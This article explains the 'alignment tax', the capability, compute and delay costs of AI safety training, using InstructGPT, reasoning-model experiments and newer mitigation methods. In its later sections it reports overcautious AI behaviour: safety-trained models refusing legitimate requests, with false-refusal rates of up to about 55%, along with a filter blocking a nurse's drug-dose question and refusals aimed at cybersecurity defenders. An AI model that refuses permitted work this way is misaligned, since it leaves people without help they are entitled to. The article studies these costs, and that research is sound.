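# How the measured cost of safety work shapes AI developers' adoption decisions

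## What does making an AI model safe cost, and to whom?

The safety cost of an AI model is the capability, money or time its developer gives up to make the model less likely to cause harm. Developers weigh that cost when deciding whether to adopt a safety measure, meaning to put it into a model or product and keep it there. Companies and officials also cite it when arguing about regulation.

Much of the writing on the cost of AI safety uses the phrase "alignment tax". LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on a forum for AI safety research, defines it broadly as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, relative to building an unaligned one. That definition covers developers' time, extra computing and weaker performance as well as money. Experimental papers usually use the phrase more narrowly, for lower measured capability after alignment training, and some call this a safety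 tax. The narrower sense is better because a drop in test scores and a payroll bill are measured in different units.

### How developers build a model and make it safer

Developers build a modern AI model in stages. In pretraining, they feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio and adjust the strengths of its internal connections, usually so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It produces a base model, which contains a great deal of information but is awkward to use. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3, a base model, for a short story in French about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced more story assignments instead of a story.

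Alignment training, which comes next, aims to make the model act as its developers and users intend. The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the team used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the team had the first model answer new requests, scored the answers with the reward model and adjusted the first model towards higher scores. The ranking and scoring together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The team used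 roughly 13,000 prompts for the imitation step, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step, a tiny amount of data compared with pretraining.

Developers can use the same methods to train a model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. They can also add a filter, which is separate software that blocks harmful requests before they reach the model or harmful answers before they reach the user. Both the model and the filter can mistakenly refuse legitimate requests. This is called over-refusal, and it is a safety cost that users experience directly.

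Developers measure how safety work affects a model's capability by running benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and compare, but performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the evaluation gap, and it affects any estimate of capability lost to safety work that relies on benchmark scores.

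Inference is running a finished model to answer a request, and inference compute is the computing power this takes. A developer pays for training once per model but pays for inference every time somebody uses it, so a safety measure that adds a little work to each answer can eventually cost more than one that adds a lot of work to training.

### Performance, development and delay

The most widely useful way to classify these costs is by performance, development and time to deployment. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, proposed this division in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) had made a similar one, comparing an AI system with its rivals on performance, cost and date.

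Leike's definition of the performance cost is simple. If the unaligned model has performance Z on some capability and the more aligned model has a lower performance Z′, the alignment work has cost performance on that capability. The unaligned model is the baseline here, the thing without the safety measure against which the cost is counted. InstructGPT lost ground to GPT-3 on reading-comprehension tests and on translation from French to English, and the team won back much of the loss by mixing pretraining data into the last training step. Because the definition applies to one capability at a time, a model can lose on translation and gain on something else, and no single number falls out of it. (Leike also suggested expressing the loss as the extra inference compute needed to undo it.)

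Development cost is the staff, data and computing that go into making a model safe before release. For InstructGPT, that meant writing the RLHF software, hiring and managing contractors, buying compute and paying researchers. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that this cost about 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. His guess covers one past project, and there are good reasons not to apply the percentage to current models. Leike thought that most of the expense did not depend on the model's size, which would make the share shrink as models grew, but that developers of costlier models would choose to spend more on aligning them. InstructGPT also lacked much of what developers now count as safety. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that in most cases it followed the user's instruction even where harm could result.

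The computing cost was well below Leike's range. Ouyang and colleagues reported that training the largest InstructGPT model by reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work) and training the supervised version took 4.9, together under 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. If Leike's guess was roughly right, most of the cost was for people and infrastructure, which a figure for computing alone would leave out.

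According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute between July 13 and July 20, 2026. This newer figure does not update Leike's guess, because it covers a single week, leaves out salaries, and is a share of the company's own research computing, whereas Leike estimated a share of the full cost of developing an earlier model. Multiplying the 6% by Anthropic's total compute bill would not give a safety budget either, because that bill also covers serving customers. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put the bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

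The last cost Leike lists is time. The delay cost is what a developer loses while safety work postpones training or release, and it exists whenever customers would have paid for the less safe model in the meantime. Alignment training takes several steps in sequence, and each needs debugging and repetition. The process took about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could reuse enough code and data to produce "a pretty good model" within three months. Leike did not expect this saving to last, because developers would need new alignment methods once models did work that people struggle to check, and would have to build the infrastructure for those methods from scratch.

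Any of these costs can be negative. A base model that answers a request for a story with more story assignments is not worth much to a customer, so training it to follow instructions makes it both more valuable and better behaved. OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. The largest InstructGPT model lost points on public benchmarks but won most comparisons with GPT-3 on customers' requests, so whether its performance cost is positive or negative depends on the measure. Leike pointed out that the customer comparison does not account for content restrictions. A model that refuses legitimate requests may have a further performance cost that the preference figures leave out.

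### Who pays

Some safety costs don't appear as spending. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that in late 2026 Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to alignment and related projects. If their pay stays the same, the company's accounts show no new expense. The cost is the capability work those employees no longer do. Economists call this an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of a resource. It may be the largest part of the safety cost for a developer with scarce researchers and chips.

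*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models of its time) that divides its computing power among serving customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. The shares in its reference scenario are 45%, 50% and 5%. Extra compute for safety has to come from one of the other two uses. If it comes from serving customers, they get less service now, but stronger models arrive on schedule. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their current service but wait longer for better models. The shares are assumptions rather than figures from a real company, but the constraint is real, and someone has to decide who bears the loss.

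Developers sometimes announce who will pay for a safety measure. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work that adds about 20% to the compute used by whatever it covers, and said it would not bill customers for the extra compute (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Billing customers would have shifted the expense to them, but the monitoring would still occupy the same number of chips.

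Regulatory economics has standard terms for this distinction. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for economic analysis (EPA, 2024) define compliance cost as the private cost a firm incurs to meet a rule, and social cost as the sum of all the opportunity costs the rule imposes on society. Social cost includes compliance cost and usually other losses too. When a rule raises a product's price and people buy less of it, they lose something that no firm records as an expense. Over-refusal has a similar effect. If a filter blocks a nurse's ordinary question about a drug dose, the nurse is worse off, and the developer may never hear of it.

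Private cost can also exceed social cost. When a cautious developer loses a customer to a less cautious rival, it loses the whole sale, but much of that loss is the rival's gain. Society is worse off only to the extent that the customer ends up with a worse product or the switch leads to harm. A company that reports its lost revenue as "the cost of safety" may therefore be right about its own cost but greatly overstate the cost to society.

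The benefits of safety are just as unevenly spread. Ouyang and colleagues listed the parties with a stake in how a model behaves: the organisation that trains it, the customers who build products on it, the users of those products, and the broader population. Economists call harm to the last group, such as a cyberattack on people who have never used the model, an externality, because nobody compensates them for it. A developer that bears the full cost of preventing such harm but only part of the harm will tend to invest less in prevention than society would want, even if it has measured its costs perfectly.

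The cost of a safety measure to a developer also depends on whether its rivals adopt the same measure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in November 2026 that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. A lead exists only in relation to rivals, so if every frontier developer waited the same six weeks, nobody's lead would change, though customers would still get new models six weeks later. A cost figure from a developer acting alone therefore overstates what the measure would cost that developer under a rule binding everyone, because any lost lead is included in the figure. A common rule could still be expensive. Leike noted that even without competition, a weaker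 model is worth less to customers and a delayed one earns nothing until it is released. A national rule would also equalise costs only among the companies it covers.

### Forecasts, outcomes and baselines

An ex ante estimate is a forecast of a measure's cost made before it takes effect, and an ex post estimate is an assessment made afterwards from what happened. Smart Prosperity Institute (2015), a Canadian policy institute, calls these estimated and realised costs. The terms come from the study of environmental and other regulation, where researchers have had decades to compare the two. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, assembled 34 such comparisons from nine case studies.

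AI safety so far has few cases where cost was estimated both before and after the work. Anthropic's six-week figure was given beforehand and could grow. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported Amodei as saying that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Leike's 5–20% came after the work was done, but it was still a guess.

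A cost forecast can be wrong even when the engineering is right. The EPA guidelines warn that multiplying the added cost per unit by today's sales will misjudge the total if the higher price drives some buyers away. An ex post figure avoids that error, but it still requires a comparison with what would have happened without the measure, which nobody can observe. The baseline is therefore a judgement, which the EPA defines as the "best assessment" of how things would have gone without the rule.

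The business-as-usual adjustment subtracts what a firm would have done anyway from the cost of safety work. For InstructGPT, the adjustment could be large. Ouyang and colleagues remarked that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data simply to make them work for a particular use, and most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT. OpenAI would probably have paid for a good part of the work without considering safety. The adjustment could remove a large part of the 5–20% that Leike guessed, but no published figure shows how much.

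The cost of safety work influences a decision in three steps. First, someone measures it, for example by comparing benchmark scores with and without alignment training or by counting the hours a team spent. Then someone converts the measurement into an estimate of money, customers or months, using a baseline and assumptions about how people will respond. Finally, a developer acts on the estimate, or a company or official uses it to argue for or against a rule.

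Leike's example of DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator, illustrates all of these steps. OpenAI launched it with cautious safeguards that made some legitimate uses harder. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer safeguards and spread more widely. Those facts were observed, but the number of users OpenAI lost because of the safeguards has to be estimated. Leike declined to estimate it because the products differed in several other ways. A developer that skipped this step and attributed the whole gap in adoption to safety might drop safeguards that had driven away almost no users.

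## How is the capability lost to alignment measured?

Researchers usually measure the alignment tax by subtraction. They choose a baseline model, give it safety training, run the original and the trained version on the same tests, and subtract the second score from the first. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write this as a formula:

Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre; D_eval) − Φ(θ_safe; D_eval)

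The letter θ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. θ_pre is the model before safety training, and θ_safe is the same model afterwards. D_eval is the evaluation suite, the fixed set of tests used on both models. Φ is the rule that turns each model's answers into a score, and Δ_tax is the score before safety training minus the score after it. If a model scores 70 before safety training and 66 afterwards, the tax is 4 points. If it scores 72 afterwards, the tax is −2 because the model improved.

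The arithmetic is simple, but researchers have to decide which model counts as "before", how hard to train it, which tests to run and how to score them. Some also set the tax to zero whenever the score rises, as Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) do in *SAVeR²*. Their training method lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on maths, coding and knowledge tests from 65.50 to 64.82, and raised a 14-billion-parameter model's from 73.35 to 73.84. Under their definition the taxes are 0.68 and 0, while plain subtraction gives 0.68 and −0.49. The difference is tiny here, but the rule can mislead when scores are noisy. Even if safety training had no effect, chance would lower some scores and raise others, and an average that counted the rises as zero would show a tax.

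### The "Safety Tax" experiment

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, March 2025) applied this method to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The main model it tested was s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had made by training the general-purpose Qwen-32B-instruct on worked solutions. That training made the model much better at maths and science, but also much more willing to answer harmful questions.

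The team trained one copy of s1.1-32B on each of two safety datasets. Both pair harmful requests with refusals, but they differ in the reasoning that precedes the refusal. In DirectRefusal, which the team assembled, the reasoning is always "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, an existing dataset, the reasoning is long and depends on the request. When the request is for classified details of FBI investigations, for example, the reasoning covers why somebody might ask and what harm an answer could do. The team trained each copy on 1,000 examples, going through them five times and adjusting all of the model's parameters.

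The team tested reasoning with AIME24 (30 problems from an American mathematics competition), GPQA (multiple-choice science questions at PhD level) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). To test safety, they gave each model 1,000 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset and had a separate classifier judge the answers. The harmful score is the percentage of answers judged harmful.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful score |
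|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B, before safety training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |

Huang and colleagues wrote that average reasoning accuracy fell by "7.09%" with SafeChain and "30.91%" with DirectRefusal. These figures are percentage points, since the score fell from 63.40 to 56.31 with SafeChain and to 32.49 with DirectRefusal. The losses are about 11% and 49% of the original score, so anyone who reads the published figures as relative losses will underestimate them by more than a third.

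The dataset that made the model safer also cost more. DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than Qwen-32B-instruct, so it wiped out everything the reasoning training had added. SafeChain cost less than a quarter as much and only halved the harmful score. A tax figure quoted without the safety improvement that came with it is therefore close to useless, since the cheapest way to lose no capability is to do no safety training. (The computing cost was negligible either way. Training took about 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain, on eight high-end chips.)

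The team repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model, this time reporting only GPQA for reasoning. DirectRefusal lowered the score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by 15.16 points and that of LIMO-32B by 14.64. SafeChain lowered them by 1.01 and 8.08. LIMO-32B became no safer in exchange, as its harmful score rose slightly from 29.5 to 30.5. Huang and colleagues suggested that SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score less because a related DeepSeek model had generated the dataset. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this idea, arguing that safety data from an outside source gives a worse trade-off than data rewritten to resemble the model's own output.

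These results contradict *SafeChain* (2025), which introduced the dataset and claimed that it preserves reasoning ability. But both papers may have reported their own experiments correctly, since *SafeChain* based its conclusion on much smaller models and Huang and colleagues used only a 1,000-example subset of the data. Huang and colleagues also described the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their evidence is too narrow to support this, because they tested only supervised fine-tuning and acknowledged that reinforcement learning might give different results. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), concludes that studies of the alignment tax measure several distinct things and do not justify assuming an unavoidable loss.

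### Lost score as extra computing power

A manager who hears that a model has lost 7.09 points on three reasoning tests can't tell what that means for the business. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* suggests measuring the loss in extra inference compute, which is closer to money. If the safer model needs T% more compute to get back to the original score, the tax is T%.

One way to use the extra compute is best-of-n sampling, in which the model answers the same request n times and a checker or reward model picks the best answer. If the safer model always needs the best of two answers to match the original, it uses twice the compute, so the tax is 100%.

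Leike's other example is a model that needs the best of four answers on 10% of tasks. Leike calculates the tax as 4 × 10% = 40%, but counting only the extra answers gives 30%. For 100 tasks, the original model writes 100 answers. The safer model writes one answer for each of 90 tasks and four for each of the other 10, or 130 in total. In general, if a fraction f of tasks needs n answers, the extra compute is f × (n − 1). Leike multiplied by n instead, which counts the first answer on each of these tasks as extra, although the original model writes that answer too.

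Leike's definition gives a tax of 30%, not 40%. The 40% would be right if the model wrote an ordinary answer to each hard task, threw it away and then wrote four new ones, for a total of 140 answers. But by that rule, always taking the best of two answers would be a 200% tax, which contradicts Leike's first example.

Measuring the loss by the extra compute needed to recover it works best for small losses on tasks where a computer can check the answers. Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and a perfect checker recognises correct answers. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so a model that succeeds half the time reaches 75% with two attempts. Without a reliable checker, the second attempt helps less, and running the checker also takes compute. If p is zero, as when a model always refuses a particular legitimate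 request, more attempts don't help. Huang and colleagues did not measure how much extra compute would restore the lost reasoning scores, and nobody can work it out from the averages alone.

### The baseline and the training

The choice of baseline can turn a loss into a gain. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the SafeChain version scored 7.09 points lower than s1.1-32B but 15.55 points higher than Qwen-32B-instruct, the model s1.1-32B came from. The second comparison includes the gains from reasoning training, so it is the wrong one for a developer deciding whether to add a safety step to a finished reasoning model. It would suit a developer deciding whether to replace the old Qwen model with a safety-trained reasoning model. However, the replacement gives harmful answers nearly twice as often, 30.8% of the time compared with 16.7% for the old model.

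Papers don't always use the baseline in their own definitions. The "pre" in Sun, Zhang and colleagues' formula stands for a pretrained model, but their experiments start from Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned. Their result therefore leaves out anything the models lost or gained during that tuning. InstructGPT's losses were measured against GPT-3, a base model, so they cover all of alignment training. Although the two kinds of figure share a name, they aren't directly comparable.

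Training intensity matters just as much. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three smaller reasoning models on the DirectRefusal data and tested them after every pass through it. Updating all the parameters, as Huang and colleagues did, made the models safer but reduced their reasoning ability. Freezing the original parameters and training only a small add-on, a technique called LoRA, made the models about as safe and preserved most of their reasoning ability. The training method therefore caused part of the loss of reasoning ability in the earlier DirectRefusal experiment, and later methods have reduced such losses further.

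The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, has a similar effect. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, tried several rates on a 7-billion-parameter model and got the best balance of safety and reasoning at 0.000005. Higher rates made the model less safe and much worse at reasoning. Huang and colleagues used a rate ten times as high, 0.00005. Because the two studies used different models and data, it is unclear how much of the 30.91-point loss a lower rate would have prevented, but that loss is not a reliable estimate of how much capability safety training normally removes.

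Zhang and colleagues also held the training settings fixed and changed the safety data. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 73.5 on three maths and coding tests before safety training. Afterwards it averaged between 54.4 and 75.6, depending on the dataset. The version trained on fixed refusals with no reasoning scored lowest and still gave unsafe answers to 26.7% of harmful prompts, averaged over plain requests and two kinds of attack. A dataset with short reasoning cut the unsafe rate from 52.0% to 1.3%, and the average test score rose to 75.3. The pattern in Huang and colleagues' experiment, in which greater safety came with a greater loss of reasoning, is therefore not a general rule. A developer can lose much of a model's reasoning ability for little gain in safety.

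### The tests and the average

The measured loss depends on which skills are tested, because the same training can greatly weaken one skill and barely affect another. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on pairs of better and worse answers about company filings. This was preference training of the kind used in alignment, though not on safety data. Accuracy fell by 0.55 points at extracting details from a filing, 3.52 points at writing structured commands for software, and 30 points at sorting questions into five categories.

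The scoring rule alone can produce a measured loss. Partway through training, Yuan's model began to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Its accuracy was 61.6% when the scorer required an exact match and 98.8% when the scorer accepted both forms. Nearly all the answers were still correct in substance, but a customer whose software expects "Item 1" might count the shortened ones as wrong.

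Researchers then have to combine the test results, and an average can hide losses on individual tests. Sun, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ordinary safety fine-tuning, as a comparison for their own method, and reported an "average gain" of 33.91%. This figure is the mean of the percentage changes on ten tests, four of safety and six of general ability. The score on one safety test rose by about 301%, from 16.0 to 64.2, which outweighed all the losses on other tests.

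On the six general tests alone, the same method of averaging gives a loss of about 17%. Most of that comes from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where the score fell from 3.33 to 0.79, a loss of 76% but only 2.54 points. Averaging the six changes in points instead of percentages gives a loss of 3.3 points. The same training run can therefore be correctly reported as a gain of 34%, a loss of 17% or a loss of 3.3 points, depending on which tests are averaged and how. Sun, Zhang and colleagues warn readers to interpret the aggregate together with the individual results, but only the individual results are worth using for a tax estimate.

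Averages that exclude safety scores have the same weakness. The 7-billion-parameter model in Sun, Liu and colleagues' experiment lost only 0.68 points on average, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, fell by 6.03. Small gains in mathematics, other coding tasks and general knowledge offset less than half of that drop, and averaging divided the rest across five tests. A company that sells a programming assistant would care much more about the 6.03-point drop than about the average.

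### Random variation

Models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same model gets different scores on the same test. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each on three mathematics tests. The scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points and varied most on the smallest tests. AIME24 has 30 questions, so one question moves the score by 3.3 points. Scores also depended on the hardware, with one model's AIME24 score varying by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. The team recommended averaging at least ten runs. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) also calls accuracy comparisons on the 30-question AIME 2025 questionable.

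Huang and colleagues published one score per test, with no margin of error. After SafeChain training, the AIME24 score fell from 40 to 30, or from 12 correct answers to 9. Chance affects both scores, so their difference varies more than either score does. If each score has a standard deviation of 5 points and the two are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of about 7 points, and a 10-point fall would not be unusual even if the training had no effect.

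The other two tests give firmer evidence. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports standard deviations below 5 points on AIME and below 2 on GPQA across eight runs. If the models in the "Safety Tax" experiment varied about as much, the 7.07-point fall on GPQA is probably real. The 4.2-point fall on MATH500 is 21 questions out of 500, which is also unlikely to be due to chance. Without AIME24, the average loss with SafeChain would be 5.6 points instead of 7.09. The losses with DirectRefusal are so large that noise hardly matters.

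Training also introduces chance that rerunning the test doesn't address, because the order of the examples and other random details can produce a somewhat different model each time. Yuan trained eight versions to allow for this. Yuan also set a stricter standard for declaring a skill unharmed than "no significant difference", which researchers often report when their experiment was too small to detect one. Yuan decided in advance that a change of less than 5 points would count as no meaningful loss, and required the whole 90% confidence interval to lie inside that range. Extraction met this standard. Writing commands lost only 3.52 points on average but failed, because its confidence interval included losses of more than 5. The 5-point limit was Yuan's own judgement, and a developer that can tolerate less loss might want a tighter one, which would require more test questions.

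### Whether over-refusals count

All the reasoning tests above consist of plainly harmless questions, such as geometry problems, which safety training seldom makes a model refuse. A model can therefore keep its full score while refusing many legitimate requests.

Sun, Liu and colleagues describe their method as effectively eliminating the safety tax, and by their definition it nearly did. But the average rate of false refusals rose from 4.67% to 22.33% on three sets of legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones. It would have been 47.67% without the extra training they added to prevent over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues found a similar result. When they left ordinary requests out of the safety data, one version of their 7-billion-parameter model refused 54.7% of the legitimate requests in a test set, while its reasoning scores stayed close to the original. Adding just 100 harmless examples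 cut refusals to 12% or less.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), on models that refuse to help cybersecurity defenders, proposes that evaluations measure refusals of legitimate requests and their effect on users' work, as well as refusals of harmful requests. This would still miss part of the loss, because a model can answer a request but give less help than it could. To look for this, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four safety-trained models with counterparts that lacked the safety behaviour. They gave both versions legitimate requests that sound sensitive, in six languages, and had another AI model judge which answer was more helpful. They measured the loss as the share of comparisons won by the version without the safety behaviour.

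On the hardest set of requests, refusals accounted for most of the lost capability. On the other two sets, the versions refused at similar rates in most settings, but the judge often preferred the one without the safety behaviour, mainly because its answers were more practical and complete. Users of most other languages lost more than users of English, so an English-only test would have understated their loss.

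A share of comparisons can't be added to a number of test points because the units differ. If the judge had to pick a winner every time, two equally helpful models would each win about half the comparisons, so a figure of 50% would mean no loss. The measure also depends on the judge's preferences and on how closely the counterpart matches what the model would have been without safety training.

Over-refusals should count as lost capability, but how much they matter depends on who the customers are. In Sun, Liu and colleagues' experiment, false refusals rose by about 18 points on requests chosen to sound harmful. If such requests made up 1% of a product's traffic, the model would wrongly refuse fewer than 2 more requests in every 1,000, but a security team that asks about attacks all day could lose answers to nearly a fifth of its requests.

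## Why do estimates of the loss disagree, and has it fallen?

Published estimates of the alignment tax range from small gains to a loss of 39 points out of 58. Much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers trained the model and which tests they ran. Newer training methods recover a good part of the loss in the experiments that introduced them. But nobody has repeated the same measurement year after year, so there is no trend line for the models people use.

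### The first estimates

The earliest estimates came from two companies and disagreed. Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that modest alignment interventions did not compromise the performance of large models. Three months later, OpenAI published its InstructGPT results, which included large performance losses.

Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3's score on SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension test, fell from 69.75 to 51.95 out of 100 after reinforcement learning when the prompt contained a few solved examples. Its score for translating French into English fell from 39.93 to 26.58. Some scores rose, including its accuracy at judging whether a passage supports a conclusion, which went from 56.3% to 70.4% without solved examples.

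To repair the losses, the team mixed eight pretraining examples into the last training step for every practice request. The SQuADv2 score rose back to 69.93 and the translation score to 36.76. This roughly doubled the training time, so OpenAI recovered some of the lost performance by spending more on development. A stronger penalty for drifting away from GPT-3 would have added less training time, but it failed on the smallest model even at 100 times the usual strength.

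The repair recovered little of the loss on DROP, which tests reasoning about numbers and facts in a paragraph. The score without solved examples in the prompt fell from 27.53 to 13.08, and the repair raised it only to 15.23. A version trained only to imitate contractors' answers scored 15.79, so most of this loss probably arose before reinforcement learning, the stage the team was trying to repair.

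A month after that, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported Anthropic's results with RLHF. The team trained models of many sizes and averaged their accuracy on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language. The small models lost accuracy after RLHF, a tax the team called "severe". The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored higher after RLHF when the prompt had no solved examples, and about the same when it had some. The team answered the question of whether alignment training compromises capabilities with "an almost-categorical no".

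The idea that only small models lose performance comes from Bai and colleagues' results at Anthropic, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. They noted that they had collected their human feedback using 52-billion-parameter models, so the training data may have suited large models better. OpenAI's figures also contradict the idea. Before OpenAI mixed pretraining data into the training to reduce the losses, the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT lost 17.8 points on SQuADv2 when prompts included solved examples, while the 1.3-billion and 6-billion-parameter versions lost 10.8 and 10.0. With the same kind of prompt, the largest model also lost the most on DROP and translation. Different tests explain part of the disagreement, but both companies used HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a text. Anthropic's large models improved on it, while OpenAI's largest model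 got worse until the pretraining data was added.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) moved the question to open models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters and compared a wide range of remedies. The best was model averaging, which blends the parameters of the model before and after alignment training:

θ_blend = α·θ_aligned + (1 − α)·θ_original

The blend is the aligned model when α is 1 and the original model when α is 0. The paper refines this by letting α differ between layers of the network, so the blend can stay close to the original where that preserves the most ability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) concluded that a slight loss remains even so.

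Averaging also loses some of the safety gain. Sun, Zhang and colleagues tried a simple version on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Safety fine-tuning had raised the model's score for resisting harmful requests from 44.83 to 90.48 and lowered its score for following instructions from 64.33 to 57.30. The averaged model scored 66.65 for resisting harmful requests and 61.74 for following instructions. It recovered about 63% of the lost ability and lost about half of the safety gain, which is roughly what one would expect from undoing half of the training.

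### How newer methods reduce the loss

The remedies of 2025 and 2026 try to avoid the damage instead of undoing it afterwards. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* does this by changing the training data. Its method, DGR, has the model rewrite existing safety reasoning, and then the final answer, in its own words before training on the result. If a rewrite runs too long or turns into commentary on the task, DGR keeps the original text. The idea is that training on text unlike its own output shifts the model away from habits its reasoning depends on. With the number of examples held at 600, reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4% as the rewritten share went from none to all, which is good evidence that the rewriting matters.

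The paper reports improvements of "+30.2%" and "+21.2%" over plain fine-tuning on two safety datasets. These are percentage points, and they measure recovery of lost reasoning performance, not progress beyond the original model. Plain fine-tuning on DirectRefusal, the fixed-refusal dataset from the "Safety Tax" study, cut the average reasoning score from 57.8 to 18.5, and DGR brought it back to 48.7. On a third dataset, STAR-1, the improvement was only 3.4 points.

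Sun, Zhang and colleagues leave the data alone and change the training updates. Each update moves the model's parameters in some direction, and part of that movement may damage general ability. Their method takes a small set of helpful and truthful answers, works out which directions affect the model's performance on them, and removes those directions from every safety update:

g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg)

Here g is the safety update, the columns of U are the directions to protect, and g̃ is the part of g that is orthogonal (at right angles) to those directions. For example, if g is (3, 4) and the first coordinate lies along a protected direction, the model moves by (0, 4).

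The protection covers only abilities that the chosen examples represent, and it is exact only for very small steps. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method restored nearly all of the lost instruction-following. It made almost no difference on AdvGLUE, which tests how well a model copes with deliberately misleading wording. Plain training lowered the AdvGLUE score from 77.55 to 69.48, and with the method the score was 69.72. The method also increased training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes.

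SAVeR², the method of Sun, Liu and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when its answer passes a check. A program can check a sum or run code, but safety is harder to verify, so the team had GPT-4o grade whether the model recognised a harmful request, avoided harmful content, kept its answer consistent with its reasoning, and offered something useful along with the refusal. The method trains the model on safety and reasoning together, and when a safety update works against a reasoning update, it removes the conflicting part. In the (3, 4) example, it would cut the 3 only if that movement made reasoning worse.

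SAVeR² left the 7-billion-parameter model's average score almost unchanged, partly because the training included maths and programming practice. When the team removed that practice, the score on one set of programming problems fell from 33.73 to 30.13. A fair estimate of the loss from safety training would compare the SAVeR²-trained model with the original model given only the practice, but the published comparison uses the original model with no practice.

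Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, start much earlier. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, using synthetic documents for about 1% of the training text. In these documents, AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well. Before any further training, the documents reduced the share of test questions on which the model chose the misaligned action from 45% to 9%. Part of this benefit survived ordinary alignment training, and adding the documents only in the last 1% of base-model training produced most of the benefit. A late addition can reduce development cost because it can use an existing model, whereas each full training run took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip.

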